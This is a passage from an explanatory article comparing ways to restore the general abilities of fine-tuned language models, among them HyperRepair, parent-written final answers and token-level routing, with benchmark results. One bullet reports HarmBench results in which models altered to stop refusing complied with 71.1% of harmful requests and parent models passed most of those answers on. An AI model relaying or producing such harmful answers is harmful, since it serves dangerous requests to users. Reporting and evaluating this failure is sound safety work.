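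Fitting the repair to each model also mattered less than having a side network at all. Using one shared side network for all the Qwen models lowered the general score by 2.2 points, out of a total improvement of about seven. HyperRepair therefore makes most sense for a company that hosts many fine-tuned versions of the same parent. Someone with a single damaged model could train one side network directly, or distil from the parent.

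### Letting the parent write the final answer

Tang and colleagues, who trained the nutrition models described earlier, combine the two models' answers instead of their weights. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The parent then receives the question and that answer, without the reasoning behind it. Its instructions are to return the answer unchanged unless it contains a definite error or breaks an explicit requirement. For maths and coding, the prompt ends by repeating the original question. Without this repetition, the share of maths replies that followed all the format rules fell from 45.8% to 36.1%.

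In the polynomial problem mentioned earlier, the parent kept the fine-tuned model's calculation and replaced its capital R with a lower-case r.

Across 19 pairs of models, this method kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and closed 94.2% of the gap in general abilities. The maths models scored 53.8% on AIME 2024, 2.2 points below the fine-tuned models alone. The nutrition system replied in the user's language 73.7% of the time, almost as often as the parent models alone, although this test again relied on the imperfect search for English phrases.

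A second attempt alone does not explain these results. When each model received its own first answer, the parent models' nutrition estimates stayed as poor as before, and the fine-tuned models still answered in English.

The method needs only text from each model, so the model that writes the final answer can be a commercial one. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average nutrition error of 17.4, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had 16.5. When Gemini received the smaller model's answers, its error fell to 14.1.

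The method requires two model calls, one after the other. Tang and colleagues describe the overhead as modest, because on AIME the fine-tuned models wrote about 13,800 tokens and the parents added only 700. But the overhead can be much larger for a question that the parent could have answered alone. On CoQA, the coding models wrote about 13,000 tokens before the parents wrote answers averaging 41 tokens. For nutrition estimates, where the fine-tuned models' answers were short, the parents wrote about twice as much.

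The method failed in several ways:

- Parents with seven billion parameters often returned only the final number in a box and dropped the words or sections that the question required. They followed format rules 7.5 points less often than they did alone. For parents with 32 billion parameters, the gap was 1.8 points.
- The parents mostly passed on harmful answers. On HarmBench, seven parents complied with 17.4% of requests, and versions altered to stop refusing complied with 71.1%. With the altered models' answers in their prompts, the parents complied with 62.3%.
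- The fine-tuned model sometimes ran out of space or repeated itself endlessly. The parent then had to answer alone, which happened for 3.7% of the maths problems with format rules.

The safety failure follows from an instruction to keep the given answer unless it breaks a stated requirement. A product that uses this method should check whether requests are harmful before passing them to the fine-tuned model.

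### Keeping both models and choosing between them

A trainer can also leave both models unchanged and send each request to one of them, as in the food app described earlier, so that each request needs only one model call. But both models take up memory, and no single answer can combine their strengths. On maths problems with format rules, the method of Tang and colleagues gave 30.7% fully acceptable answers, 3.5 points more than the perfect router described earlier. On programming problems that required exactly three comment lines, the figures were 20.7% for their method and 18.7% for a perfect router.

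Routing takes much less memory if the trainer used LoRA and kept the additions separate from the parent's weights. Switching these additions off then restores the parent exactly. In the rank-8 example from the first section, the additions take up 0.4% as much space as the original matrix.

This option may make HyperRepair unnecessary for the models it was used to repair, which were all LoRA models. HyperRepair's gate already has to tell general prompts from target-task prompts. A router that did this equally well could switch the adapter off for general prompts and recover the parent's full general score. The researchers compared HyperRepair with three other methods, but not with this one. HyperRepair is still useful when someone has merged the adapter into the weights and deleted the separate copy.

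A system can also choose between models at each token. In *CPR for LLMs*, Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026) let the parent write most of an answer and use the fine-tuned model where the parent is likely to go wrong. They run both models on the target training data and mark the tokens that only the fine-tuned model predicts correctly. They then train a small network to recognise these positions from the parent's internal state, and average its output with its recent outputs to avoid rapid switching. The parent chooses the next token when the average is below 0.35, the fine-tuned model does when it is above 0.65, and the system blends their probabilities in between.

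The table gives average scores for Llama 3.1 8B after training on school maths. RouteLLM is an existing router that picks one model for the whole question. The last row is calculated by assuming a router that always sends maths to the fine-tuned model and everything else to the parent.

| Method | Maths | General |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 38.3 | 63.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| RouteLLM | 55.4 | 49.3 |
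| Averaging both models' probabilities | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| Token-level routing | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| Perfect routing by topic | 54.9 | 63.4 |

RouteLLM did badly because it sent nearly everything to the fine-tuned model. It is designed to choose between a strong and a weak model, which is a different problem from recognising a topic. Across the four model-subject pairs that Ki and colleagues tested, token-level routing scored only about two points higher on the combined average than perfect routing by topic.

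With a stronger specialist, choosing the model by topic would have been better for the target task. OpenMath2, the maths model, scored 85.4% on the maths tests, but token-level routing between it and its parent scored only 73.0%, losing about a quarter of OpenMath2's gain over its parent. With a small Qwen maths model, routing lost almost half of the gain.

Token-level routing called the fine-tuned model for about a third of tokens and took 1.4 times as long as that model alone. Averaging the two models' probabilities took about twice as long, and it can fail completely when the fine-tuned model gives a wrong word a very high probability. Tang and colleagues tried averaging on the nutrition models. After the name of a food, these models gave the English word "contributes" such a high probability that it was often chosen even in replies to non-English users. With Gemma, the averaged system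 replied in the user's language only 11% of the time, compared with 96% when the parent model wrote the final answer.

### Choosing a repair

Every repair needs test questions for the old and new abilities. The table lists what else each one requires.

| Repair | Parent | General data | Target data | Extra inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Weights | Only to choose λ | Only to choose λ | None |
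| DG-Hard | Weights | None | None | None |
| HyperRepair | Weights, to measure internal states | 150 prompts, plus labelled examples for the earlier training | None, but prompts from other tasks for the earlier training | A small side network |
| Parent writes the final answer | Text access | None | None | A second model call |
| Two models, one chosen per request | Text access | Prompts to set up the router | Prompts to set up the router | The router, and memory for two models |
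| Removable LoRA adapter, switched per request | Weights | Prompts to set up the router | Prompts to set up the router | The router |
| Token-level routing | Weights | None | Examples with answers | About 40% more time, and memory for two models |

Routing whole requests is the best first choice if the product's requests are easy to sort, because each model then behaves exactly as it did in testing. If single requests often need both old and new abilities, the approach with the best evidence is to have the parent write the final answer, as long as users can wait for two calls. If the product has room for only one model and no removable adapter, the trainer can build several interpolated copies and a DG-Hard copy within about an hour, then use test results to choose between them.
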